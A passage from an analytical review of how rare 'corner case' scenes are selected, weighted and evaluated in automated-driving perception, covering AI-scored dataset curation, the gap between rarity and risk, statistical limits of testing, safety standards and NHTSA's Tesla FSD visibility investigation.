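The prompt based the tiers on complexity and risk as well as long-tail factors, so a busy junction with a near miss could score higher than a quiet road with an escaped ostrich, even if junctions like that are far more common. The comparison is also slightly circular, because Waymo used Gemini to search for some of the scenes. It is evidence that the dataset contains more scenes that Gemini rates as difficult and unusual, but it is weak evidence of how often vehicles encounter such scenes.

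Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used scores from an AI model to choose scenes for the *nuReasoning* dataset. They started with more than 100,000 clips, each 30 seconds long, that engineers at Motional, a developer of automated vehicles, had already filtered from the company's logs. Gemini 3.1 Pro received one front-camera image per second, with a prompt to describe the scene and the vehicle's behaviour, identify anything unusual, and assess how critical the scene was for safety and how rare it was in standard driving datasets. Gemini then scored the scene from 1 to 10, based mainly on how it affected the vehicle's behaviour and secondarily on its rarity.

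| Score | What the clip shows | Share of the final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Normal driving | None |
| 3–4 | Something mildly unusual that does not affect the vehicle | None |
| 5–6 | Something unusual that makes the vehicle slow down, yield, stop or keep more distance | 81.3% |
| 7–8 | Raised risk, such as strong braking or an evasive lane change | 18.3% |
| 9–10 | An extremely rare and dangerous event, such as an imminent collision | 0.4% |

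Under this rubric, a deer grazing behind a fence scores at most 4, however rarely deer appear in the data. This is sensible for a dataset about driving decisions, but it relies on the recorded vehicle having detected the hazard. If its software failed to detect a child at the kerb and the vehicle drove on unchanged, the clip could get a low score, even though an engineer working on perception would want to see it. Because only one image per second is graded, a child who is visible for half a second may not appear in any of the graded images.

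A rule-based driving score can also pick out strange clips. *DriveJudge* (2026) applied one to human driving and collected the segments where people scored badly. This finds scenes that the rules handle poorly, such as when a driver has a good reason to cross a line, but it doesn't measure how often those scenes occur.

### Has anyone checked the grades?

No study seems to have compared an AI model's rarity scores with the measured frequency of the scenes on the road, or with human ratings of rarity. Xu and colleagues report neither comparison for Gemini's scores.

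In nuReasoning, experts reviewed the clips that Gemini had scored 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72% as valid long-tail scenes. This shows that most of the selected clips changed the vehicle's behaviour in a way that experts considered significant. Nobody reviewed the clips with lower scores, so the review does not show how many long-tail scenes Gemini missed. If all confirmed clips went into the dataset of 20,000, Gemini selected about 24,500 clips and left at least 75,000 unreviewed. If 5% of these were also long-tail, the team lost more than 3,700 scenes.

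Waymo could test the scores directly, without much difficulty, by counting how often each type of scene appears in a complete set of logs and checking whether the less frequent types score higher. A smaller test could use the Finnish figures. In January, snowy surfaces account for 31% of kilometres, icy ones for 12% and sleet for 1%, so if the model's scores reflect exposure, clips of sleet from Finland should score highest and clips of snowy surfaces lowest. Human ratings would be easier to collect, but they would only show whether the model gives high scores to the scenes people find strange.

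### What curation does to the numbers

Enriching a dataset with rare scenes is often the right decision, since a random sample of Waymo's miles would be more than 99.9% ordinary driving. However, results from the enriched data do not apply directly to ordinary driving. In *DriveJudge*, human annotators judged 15.3% of the collected two-second windows to be driving failures, and the team raised the share to 23.3% in the test set, but neither figure measures how often people drive badly.

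Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of normal windows. In 1,000 windows with 233 failures, it gives 186 correct alarms and 77 false ones, so 71% of its alarms are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 windows were failures, the same monitor would give 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only 7% would be correct.

A team could correct for the enrichment if it recorded what share of each scene type it kept. For example, a dataset might have 500 clips of debris and 500 of difficult intersections. If the team kept every debris clip but only one in ten intersection clips, the original logs contained ten times as many intersection clips as debris clips. Xu and colleagues do not publish such shares. Huang, Liu and colleagues say that their score ranges do not show how often events occur in routine driving.

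Datasets can also contain too little dangerous driving. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared an older Waymo dataset with robotaxi trips they filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix. The Waymo data had too few short gaps between vehicles and too little abrupt braking. The choice of clips may be one reason, but Waymo also smooths the recorded paths, and the two datasets cover different cities and software versions. Dashcams would cover more places than a fleet, but their footage can also lack incidents. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *Dash2Sim*, used dashcam videos to reconstruct 4,244 roadwork scenes across 17 US cities, all from drivers who finished their routes without incident.

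A more serious problem is that a rarity score that includes danger can't be used to test whether rare scenes are dangerous. In an invented set of 400 scenes, with 100 for each combination of rare or common and dangerous or harmless, rarity and danger are unrelated because half of the rare scenes and half of the common ones are dangerous. If each scene gets one point for being rare and one for being dangerous, every scene with two points is dangerous and every scene with none is harmless, so the score appears to predict danger well.

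If the team keeps only scenes with at least one point, the error reverses. The 100 common scenes that remain are all dangerous, while only half of the 200 rare ones are. Anyone studying only these scenes would conclude that rarity makes a scene safer. The selections for nuReasoning and the Waymo dataset are less extreme, but both favour dangerous or demanding scenes, so the same distortion could affect them.

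The nuReasoning prompt already has Gemini write separate assessments of safety and rarity before it gives the combined score. Having it also give a separate number for each would take almost no extra work. The rarity number would still be a model's estimate of what is unusual in driving datasets, most of which contain little snow.

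## Can the rarity of a scene be turned into a measure of risk?

Rarity alone cannot measure risk, because it describes only exposure, which is how often a vehicle meets a scene. Risk, as described in the first section, is exposure multiplied by the probability of an accident and by severity. When the danger comes from a perception error, the probability of an accident depends on both the chance that perception fails in the scene and the chance that the failure leads to harm.

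$$\text{risk per km} = \text{encounters per km} \times P(\text{failure}\mid\text{scene}) \times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{failure}) \times \text{severity}$$

A rarity score that reflects real driving helps to estimate encounters per kilometre, but not the other factors. The three scenes below, with invented numbers, show how much those factors matter. Harm here means serious harm, so severity is the same in every row.

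| Scene | Encounters per km | Perception fails | A failure causes harm | Risk per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person lying on an unlit road | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 5 in 10⁸ |
| Statue of a horse in a front garden | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 10¹² |
| Pedestrian at a crossing | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10⁹ |

The person and the statue are equally rare and equally hard for the network, but the scene with the person is 10,000 times as risky. By these numbers, a fleet that drives 100 million km a year would have five cases of serious harm a year from the scene with the person, one every ten years from the crossing, and one every 2,000 years from the statue.

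Rarity and the network's failure rate together are still not enough to measure risk. Perception fails five times as often per kilometre on the statue as at the crossing, so a team that ranked scenes by number of failures would work on the statue first, even though the crossing is 200 times as risky.

Rarity also depends on how finely a team divides its scenes. If it splits "person lying on the road" into ten equally common kinds by clothing and lighting, each kind is ten times rarer, but the total risk stays the same. Kinds of scene that each carry negligible risk can also add up, and 10,000 kinds like the statue would together be as dangerous as the person on the road. It therefore makes more sense to compare groups of scenes that one improvement could fix than individual scenes.

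### How little a clean test shows

The failure rate looks like the easiest factor to measure, since a team can simply test the network on images of the scene. But small tests prove very little. Suppose a network has no failure on three test images, the number that Breitenstein and colleagues used for each type of corner case. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the images are independent, the chance of three clean results is $(1-p)^3$. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

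$$(1-p)^3 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

In other words, a network that fails on 63% of such images would still pass the test one time in twenty.

With $n$ clean images, the bound is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large. It is 9.5% for 30 images and 1% for 300. A team would need about 30,000 images without a failure to support the crossing's failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

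If a team wants to measure a failure rate instead of just bounding it, it needs even more data. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the approximate number of independent samples needed to estimate a small probability $p$ with a relative error of $\epsilon$:

$$N \gtrsim \frac{1}{p\,\epsilon^2}$$

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and an error of 10%, that is a million samples.

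Successive video frames are not independent, so counting frames overstates the number of samples. A child who is in view for three seconds appears in 30 frames at ten frames per second, always in the same coat and the same light. If the network either finds her in every frame or misses her in every frame, the clip counts as one sample, and finding her only shows that the failure rate is below 95%. Even if the correlation between any two frames is 0.5, the 30 frames are equivalent to about two independent ones.

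The correlation between frames also affects how often misses put the car in danger. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in half of all frames, and the car is in trouble only after ten misses in a row. If the frames were independent, a given run of ten would all be misses about once in a thousand times. If the result is always the same in all ten frames, this happens half the time. The same failure rate per image can therefore correspond to risks that differ by a factor of about 500.

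### Scenes nobody has counted

Exposure is hard to estimate for scenes that a fleet has never encountered. By the same reasoning as for the test images, a scene that has not appeared in 10 million km could still have a true frequency as high as 3 in 10 million km. If it had the same failure and harm rates as the person on the road, its risk would be 1.5 in 10⁸ per km, or 15 times that of the crossing. So a scene can be important even if it is absent from a large set of logs. This calculation also works only for scenes that somebody has thought of, because a scene has to be identified before anyone can look up its count.

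The chance that a failure leads to harm is probably the hardest factor to estimate. Criticality measures such as time to collision help, but they estimate how urgent a situation is rather than how often it ends in an injury. The chance also depends on the whole vehicle, since a radar may detect a pedestrian that the camera network missed. To show directly that only one failure in 100,000 causes harm, as in the statue example, a team would need to observe about 300,000 failures without an injury.

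Engineers also have to measure this chance on actual failures. If a network mostly misses people more than 100 metres away, few of its misses will cause harm, even if the scene as a whole is dangerous. Multiplying the failure rate by the average danger of the scene would then overstate the risk. The same calculation would understate the risk if the network mostly missed people who stepped out close to the car.

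If a team's estimates of encounters, failures and harm can each be off by a factor of 10, their product can be off by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. An error that large could reverse the ranking of the crossing and either of the other scenes, although a 10,000-fold difference between the two rare scenes would usually still be visible. Rough estimates are therefore good enough to discard the statue, but not to decide whether the 20th scene on a list deserves more labels than the 30th.

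### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the rarity of safety-critical events is a root cause of the safety problems of automated driving. They argue that these events are expensive to collect and that ordinary driving data can obscure what a network could learn from the few it contains.

The argument concerns the gradient, which tells the training software how to change the network's parameters. The software estimates it by averaging the contributions $X_i$ of $n$ samples:

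$$\mu_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i$$

Liu and Feng divide all samples into normal events and critical events, $B$. They assume that the contributions of normal events average to zero. Setting each of these contributions to 0 therefore gives an estimate, $\mu_2$, with the same expected value, $\mu$, but less noise.

How much less depends on the share of critical events, $\rho_B$. The variance of a single contribution is $\sigma_1^2 = E[X^2]-\mu^2$ in the first estimate. Liu and Feng assume that squared contributions are equally large on average in critical and normal events. In the second estimate, the variance is then

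$$\sigma_2^2 = \rho_B\,E[X^2]-\mu^2 \;\le\; \rho_B\,\sigma_1^2$$

If one event in a million is critical, leaving out the normal events cuts the variance at least a million-fold.

Liu and Feng justify the assumption of equal size by pointing out that the parameters are random at the start of training. It is plausible then, but later the network handles normal events well, so critical ones probably produce much larger contributions. If their squared contributions are 10,000 times the average, the guaranteed reduction falls from a factor of a million to 100. The other assumption also fits segmentation poorly, because a network learns what pedestrians look like mainly from ordinary images.

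Ignoring normal events doesn't produce more critical ones either. If one sample in a million is critical, 10 million samples contain about ten critical ones, whichever estimate the software uses. Liu and Feng acknowledge that deciding which events are critical is also difficult. The network has to learn not only from crashes but also from near misses in which the vehicle did the right thing. Much of the recording that leads up to a crash may be uneventful and belong with the normal data.

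Liu and Feng show that the events that matter are rare and therefore hard to learn from. This doesn't imply that rare events usually matter, although their argument is sometimes taken as a reason to collect rare scenes. They define the events in $B$ by their effect on the training objective, so the statue would not belong to $B$ no matter how rarely it appears.

Rarity also makes safety hard to prove. Liu and Feng put the human fatality rate at about one per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver takes about 300 million miles without a death. Waymo's robotaxis have since driven more than 200 million miles, which makes the overall comparison with humans now realistic. Proving that a vehicle is 100 times as safe, the upper end of the demands that Liu and Feng mention, would still take 30 billion miles. A fleet's total mileage is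 also weak evidence of its safety in one kind of scene that makes up a tiny part of those miles.

### Simulating rare events

One way around the shortage is to make dangerous events happen more often in a simulator and then correct the results for their higher frequency. O'Kelly and colleagues built a simulator of motorway traffic to do this. It renders images for the tested vehicle's cameras, so it tests perception and driving together. They wanted to estimate the probability that the time to collision falls below a threshold under the distribution of normal traffic conditions, which they call the base distribution $p_0$.

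Their software does not draw scenarios from $p_0$, because almost all of them would be harmless. It runs a batch of scenarios, picks out the most dangerous ones, usually between 1% and 20%, and shifts the starting positions, speeds and driving styles of the other vehicles towards those. After several rounds it has a new distribution, $p_\theta$, that produces many more dangerous events. Each such event then counts in proportion to how likely it would have been in normal traffic:

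$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_0(x_i)}{p_\theta(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ is dangerous}]$$

Suppose the car ahead brakes abruptly in 1 of 10,000 real encounters, and the simulator raises this to 1 in 10. Abrupt braking is then 1,000 times more common in simulation, so each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 50 of 1,000 simulated encounters end in such a crash, the estimated probability of one in a real encounter is 0.05 divided by 1,000, or 1 in 20,000.

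The correction is only as accurate as the base distribution. If drivers actually brake abruptly in one of 1,000 encounters, the true probability is ten times the estimate, even if the simulator reproduces every crash correctly. O'Kelly and colleagues state that the result is meaningful only if the base distribution can be estimated. They learned theirs from videos of US motorway traffic by training an ensemble of networks to imitate the drivers. A child running after a ball does not occur in such traffic, so simulation based on it cannot show how dangerous that scene is. The perception network must also fail on rendered images about as often as on real ones.

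The method produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. That helps, but serious accidents are so rare that estimating their probability still takes many simulations. By the sample-size formula, estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million plain simulations, and a 20-fold gain reduces that to about 5 million. Liu and Feng add that the noise in this kind of sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most such tests use short scenes with few road users.

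Engineers can rank simulated failures by how often they should occur on the road, since each has a known likelihood in normal traffic. For choosing scenes, this by-product may be more valuable than the probability itself. The ranking combines how often a scene occurs with whether the system fails in it, which a dataset's rarity score cannot do.

### Predicting danger and screening recordings

Another response to rarity is to train a model to predict from a system's current state how likely a critical event is within a given time. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, using data with more than 10,000 safe states for every critical one. As with the monitor in the previous section, when critical states are this rare, most alarms are false unless the model hardly ever raises an alarm on a safe state.

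The method uses one model to discard states that are obviously safe and a second to classify the rest. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the second model, using only the episodes that ended in a critical event. This last step could inflate the predicted probabilities, because it leaves out the harmless episodes. If a state leads to a crash in one of 100 episodes, the model is adjusted using that one and not the other 99.

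Bai and colleagues tested the method on two standard simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft on the moon and making a two-legged robot walk. In both, the simulator defines the real distribution, so states appear in the training data at the right frequencies. A traffic model would have to learn from recordings in which dangerous states appear about as often as they do where the vehicle will drive. It would also need separate figures for exposure (how often the vehicle enters a given state), because it predicts only how likely harm is once the vehicle is in that state.

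Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, have the more modest goal of ranking recorded traffic so that engineers can look at the most dangerous parts first. They combine a model of the risk a driver would perceive along the road ahead with a measure of physical risk based on kinetic energy and the outlines of the vehicles. Because calculating this combined risk for every frame of a huge archive would be slow, they calculate it only for the training data and train a network to predict it from a short stretch of past motion and a map.

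On FLUID, a traffic dataset, the network reached an AUROC of 79.2% and an average precision of 82.5%. These figures suggest that a large share of the test segments counted as hazardous, because a detector with this AUROC would normally have a far lower average precision if hazards were rare. In ordinary driving logs, where hazards are rare, most of the top-ranked segments could therefore be false alarms.

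Engineers who use the screening only for ranking do not need to estimate how often each scene occurs. The screening still assumes that the training recordings resemble the archive and that the hand-built risk formula reflects real danger. Because the network receives the positions and speeds of all road users as input, it can find a close encounter with a cyclist but cannot show whether a segmentation network would have missed the cyclist in the camera images. A team would have to run its segmentation network on the highest-ranked segments to find that out.

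### Exposure, severity and controllability in the standards

Car makers have rated risks in a similar way for years under ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In the hazard analysis in *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (probably fatal). Exposure to the driving situation runs from E1 (very rare) to E4 (common). Controllability, the ability of the driver or others involved to prevent the harm, runs from C1 (easy) to C3 (hard or impossible).

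The three ratings determine a safety integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. A hazard that is probably fatal and hard to control gets level D if the situation is common, but only level A if it is very rare. Rarity therefore lowers the requirements, but the other two ratings still distinguish deadly rare hazards from harmless ones.

In the risk chain, controllability roughly corresponds to the chance that a failure leads to harm. The analysis does not rate the chance of the failure itself. It assumes that the malfunction happens, and the level it assigns determines how much effort must go into preventing it.

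The exposure classes are also very coarse for scenes like the invented ones. A person who drives 15,000 km a year would encounter someone lying on an unlit road about once in 67 years, and the statue just as rarely, so both scenes would fall into the lowest class. A fleet that drives 100 million km a year would encounter each of them a hundred times a year.

A more basic limit is that ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and excludes nominal performance. If a network labels a child as road because it learned too little about children, no part of the vehicle has broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards from such functional insufficiencies, where the specification is incomplete or the system does not perform well enough. It applies especially to functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms, and it includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver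 who stops watching the road.

The standard's central concept for corner cases is the triggering condition, a specific feature of a scenario that causes the system to react hazardously. Low sun is a triggering condition if it makes the software stop detecting the car ahead. A triggering condition need not be rare, so the concept suits safety work better than most definitions of a corner case. The standard also distinguishes known from unknown hazardous scenarios. Developers should reduce the risk from both, although nobody has a count of the unknown ones.

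In December 2024, ISO published an additional document for machine learning, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full standard. It describes properties of an AI system that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains, and it covers insufficient outputs as well as systematic and hardware errors. It focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

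ISO is revising all three, but the published editions still apply and will probably not be replaced soon. The vocabulary for the next edition of ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*) was still a working draft in March 2026. The new edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, and ISO lists the AI specification as due for revision.

### Glare, fog and dust in front of Tesla's cameras

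A condition can matter without being rare, as an ongoing US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows. FSD is a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires human supervision. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. When it closed this stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected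 it.

NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common". Breitenstein and colleagues' list of corner cases puts a camera blinded by the sun on the lowest level, which is supposed to be the easiest to detect. If NHTSA's concerns are right, a widely sold system had trouble detecting even this kind of corner case in time.

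The crashes involve every factor in the chain. Drivers often encounter low sun, so exposure is high. Cameras perform worse in it, which makes a failure more likely. A late warning leaves the driver little time to prevent the crash, so a failure more often causes harm. NHTSA therefore asks how far FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to alert the driver. It also asks why Tesla changed one visibility warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

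The letter quotes a post in which Tesla claims that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". At that rate, Tesla's cars would meet each of the two rare scenes in the invented example about 330 times a day. But frequent encounters make a system safer only if someone notices and corrects the failures. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

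Tesla began developing an update to the visibility software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Nine crashes do not prove that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver in the same fog, and NHTSA has not yet concluded that FSD has a defect. A comparison would need to include how many miles FSD has driven in poor visibility. The agency has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, which would give crashes per FSD mile but not per mile in glare or fog. It has also asked how many training and test examples contain fog, glare or dust, but those counts would not show how far FSD has driven in such conditions.

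In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. According to the opening document, the case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the letter's 24 questions, including the one about details of each crash. The mileage figures were still due on 12 August. There seems to have been no recall or closure since then.

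Tesla could estimate the missing exposure figure by matching the times and places of FSD trips with weather records and the position of the sun. Airborne dust would be harder to reconstruct, because weather records don't include the cloud behind a lorry on a dirt road.

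## Does training on the scenes judged relevant make perception safer?

Training on the scenes judged relevant seems to help a little on similar scenes. Networks trained on these scenes, or with a higher penalty for missing people in danger, usually detect a few more of those people in tests. However, much of the gain often comes from more pedestrians in the data or from longer training, and none of the studies below measured accidents on the road.

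### Driving by the network's labels

*A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022) reports the most direct test for segmentation. Two steering wheels were connected to the CARLA simulator. One person drives and sees only a segmentation network's labels for each frame, plus the speed and the state of the traffic lights. A second person sees the true scene and brakes or steers if the first is about to cause an accident. The software then saves the last three seconds as 30 frames.

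This method selects dangerous scenes that the network labels badly. Because the second person sees the true scene, the method can catch a pedestrian the network missed, even when the network was completely confident in its wrong label.

The team stopped training the network early so that it would make many errors, and interventions came every 3.34 km on average. The paper contrasts this with about 67,600 km between accidents for real automated vehicles, but an intervention in a simulator with a deliberately weak network is not comparable to an accident.

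Kowol and colleagues collected 50 corner cases involving pedestrians and replaced 1,500 ordinary training frames with 1,500 frames from these cases. This kept the number of images constant but raised the average number of pedestrian pixels from about 3,600 to 6,200. They also built a control set from ordinary scenes with almost as many pedestrian pixels (6,100). They trained a network fully on each set and tested it on 21 new corner cases and 21 ordinary scenes. The figures are averages over five experiments.

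| Training images | Pedestrian IoU, corner cases (%) | mIoU, corner cases (%) | Pedestrian IoU, ordinary scenes (%) | mIoU, ordinary scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.0 | 69.5 | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| Ordinary, with more pedestrians | 54.0 | 69.1 | 55.9 | 75.5 |
| With 50 corner cases | 56.8 | 71.7 | 53.8 | 75.2 |

Training on the corner cases raised pedestrian IoU on dangerous scenes by 10.8 points. Training on extra pedestrians alone raised it by 8.0, so choosing dangerous scenes can account for at most 2.8 points. According to the paper's text, extra pedestrians had no positive effect and the corner cases brought a gain of 2.19%. This contradicts the paper's table, where 2.19 points is the gain in mIoU, so the team probably read the wrong column.

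In a second round of driving, the same two people drove with each of the three networks without knowing which one they were using. They needed 13 interventions in 121 km with the original network (one every 9 km), 21 in 163 km with the control (one every 8 km), and 11 in 153 km with the network trained on corner cases (one every 14 km). In this round, the extra pedestrians did not make interventions less frequent, although they accounted for most of the gain in IoU.

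This result is more encouraging than the IoU figures because interventions measure safety more directly. But the numbers are small, and if the control and the corner-case network were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly 15% of the time.

### Choosing images by uncertainty

Collecting 50 cases with two drivers took at least 167 km of simulated driving, but software can search recordings much faster. Heidecker and colleagues selected a network's training images with the method described earlier, which measures how much the network's outputs vary over repeated runs. They split the training images of NuImages, a street dataset related to nuScenes, into four parts and trained the network on the first. They then added every image from the second part in which the method predicted at least one corner case, retrained the network, and repeated the process with the remaining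 parts.

Heidecker and colleagues' final network did better than one trained on all the images, despite using about 6,000 (10%) fewer. However, the method found a corner case in almost every image, so it excluded few of them. They did not compare the method with leaving out 10% of the images at random. Training in stages may also have helped by itself, and they have not yet checked whether the result is statistically consistent.

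Uncertainty identifies difficult objects because a network's outputs vary mainly when the image contains too little information, as with a distant cyclist behind a hedge, or when the training data included too few similar objects. Neither cause depends on whether the vehicle could hit the object. The cyclist can get a high uncertainty, while a toddler whom the network labels as road in every run gets none.

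On the NuImages test images, 18,542 of the 136,074 labelled objects had no matching detection after ten runs, more than the 17,223 detections that counted as corner cases. Heidecker and colleagues did not measure how much a detected corner case matters for safety, and they leave that to future work.

Difficult objects are not always the best ones to train on either. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) started with a lidar detector trained on a tenth of a Waymo dataset. They used several methods to choose another 1,268 vehicles for people to label, and retrained the detector.

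| How the method chose vehicles | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 87.3 |
| Vehicles the detector got wrong or was unsure about | 86.5 |
| Vehicles on which five detectors disagreed | 86.9 |
| The same, without distant vehicles or those with few lidar points | 88.6 |

Selecting the detector's errors for training did worse than selecting examples at random, even though this method had access to the ground truth. Jiang and colleagues explain that more examples cannot help with a vehicle that is almost invisible. Their filter removes vehicles more than 50 metres away, so it happens to favour nearer vehicles, which are more likely to matter for safety, but they did not test for danger.

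A team can also choose the classes it cares about. Tsujimoto (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, compared two training sets of equal size from nuScenes. One was a random 20% of the data. The other was a random 10% plus another 10% that a vision-language model had selected for bicycles and motorcycles. The selected data raised average precision from 7.5% to 11.2% for bicycles and from 31.1% to 34.6% for motorcycles, but lowered it from 59.7% to 58.1% for buses and from 73.2% to 72.9% for pedestrians.

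Careful selection helps a team with a fixed labelling budget. But a detector trained on all of the data reached 37.4% for bicycles, so selection recovered only a small part of the performance lost to missing labels.

### Penalising dangerous errors more

Instead of changing the images, engineers can change the penalty for errors during training, much as the relevance weight does in the loss-based definition of corner cases. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* modifies the focal loss, a common penalty that gives less weight to objects the detector already finds easily:

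$$\mathrm{FL}_\kappa = -\alpha\,(1-p)^{\,2-\kappa}\,\log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the detector assigns to the correct class, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\kappa$ runs from 0 for a harmless pedestrian to 1 for a critical one. The worst-case time to collision determines two thirds of $\kappa$, and distance determines the other third. When $\kappa = 0$, the formula is the ordinary focal loss.

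For a pedestrian with $\kappa = 1$, the penalty is ten times the ordinary one if $p$ is 0.9, twice the ordinary one if $p$ is 0.5, and only 1% higher if $p$ is 0.01. The formula therefore raises the penalty by the smallest proportion for the pedestrians whom the detector is closest to missing entirely, although their ordinary penalty is already high.

The researchers tested the new loss on nuScenes with two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS. They counted 159 pedestrians as critical, meaning those who were within 20 metres and had a time to collision below 1.7 seconds. The numbers of people below correspond to the recall percentages in the paper.

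| Detector | Loss | Critical pedestrians found | Recall, non-critical (%) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Ordinary | 140 | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| RetinaNet | Safety-adapted | 144 | 43.3 | 44.0 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 146 | 64.9 | 47.6 |
| FCOS | Safety-adapted | 151 | 64.4 | 47.4 |

With the new loss, one detector found four more people and the other found five more, while performance elsewhere barely worsened, but these are too few extra detections to be sure of the effect. When the exponent was lowered from 2 to 1 for every object, regardless of danger, RetinaNet found 143 critical pedestrians, one fewer than with the new loss, but FCOS found only 132. When $\kappa$ was based on distance alone, each detector found exactly as many as with the full formula, though with more false alarms.

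The training did not optimise recall, but the researchers defined the critical zone by the same time to collision and distance that they used in the loss. The test therefore shows that the weights affected the detectors, but it cannot show that the people given the most weight are those in most danger.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, instead weight the parts of a single object. Their ego-centric IoU compares predicted and true boxes as seen from above, and gives each point of the true box a weight that depends on its distance $d$ from the vehicle and the distance $d_c$ of the box's centre:

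$$\omega = \left(\frac{d_c}{d}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a car four metres long centred 10 metres ahead has a weight of 1.25 at its near end and 0.83 at its far end. A detector trained with this measure learns to cover the near side of an object, which the vehicle would hit first.

The team tested the idea by training an existing camera detector further on KITTI with ego-centric weights. Its mAP rose from 7.23% to 10.07% when detections were judged correct by ego-centric IoU, the same quantity the team had optimised. Further training with ordinary IoU also raised this score, to 9.36%, so the weights account for only a quarter of the gain. Standard mAP was 7.42% with the weights and 7.21% without them. These are the best results from ten runs, so luck may explain such a small difference. For pedestrians, the ego-centric score fell from 5.59% to 5.26%, below that of the original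 detector.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, is more convincing. It compares two camera detectors after the same amount of extra training on nuScenes with either the original loss or the ego-centric one, averaging three runs. The ego-centric loss improved both standard and safety-oriented scores by about a point or less. For one detector, mAP rose from 46.9% to as much as 47.6%.

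The team then added the ego-centric loss to the training of SparseDrive, an end-to-end network that detects objects and plans a path. The table shows averages over ten training runs, with $\alpha = 4$.

| Measure | Original loss | With ego-centric loss |
|---|---|---|
| Planned paths with a collision (%) | 0.111 | 0.078 |
| Ego-centric IoU (%) | 42.46 | 43.25 |
| Ordinary IoU (%) | 43.97 | 43.51 |
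| nuScenes detection score (%) | 52.43 | 51.46 |
| Tracking accuracy (%) | 36.97 | 36.23 |
| Distance from the human driver's path (m) | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Most measures of accuracy got slightly worse, but collisions fell by 30%. The drop is better evidence than a gain in ego-centric IoU, because the team did not add the collision rate to the loss. In absolute terms, though, the drop is about three collisions per 10,000 planned paths, and the paper does not report how much the rate varied between the ten runs.

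### Do the gains carry over to the road?

The SparseDrive test uses recordings. The software checks each planned path against the recorded positions of other road users, who cannot react to the new path, and the vehicle's earlier errors do not affect the situations it faces later. In A-Eye, people do drive, but only in a simulator, which also produced all the training images.

A network can perform far worse when conditions change, even within one simulator. In *survAIval*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2023) trained a network on clear CARLA scenes. Its pedestrian IoU was 48.7% in clear scenes and 2.4% in simulated fog. Real streets differ from CARLA in many more ways than foggy scenes differ from clear ones, so a gain of a few points in the simulator could easily disappear on the road.

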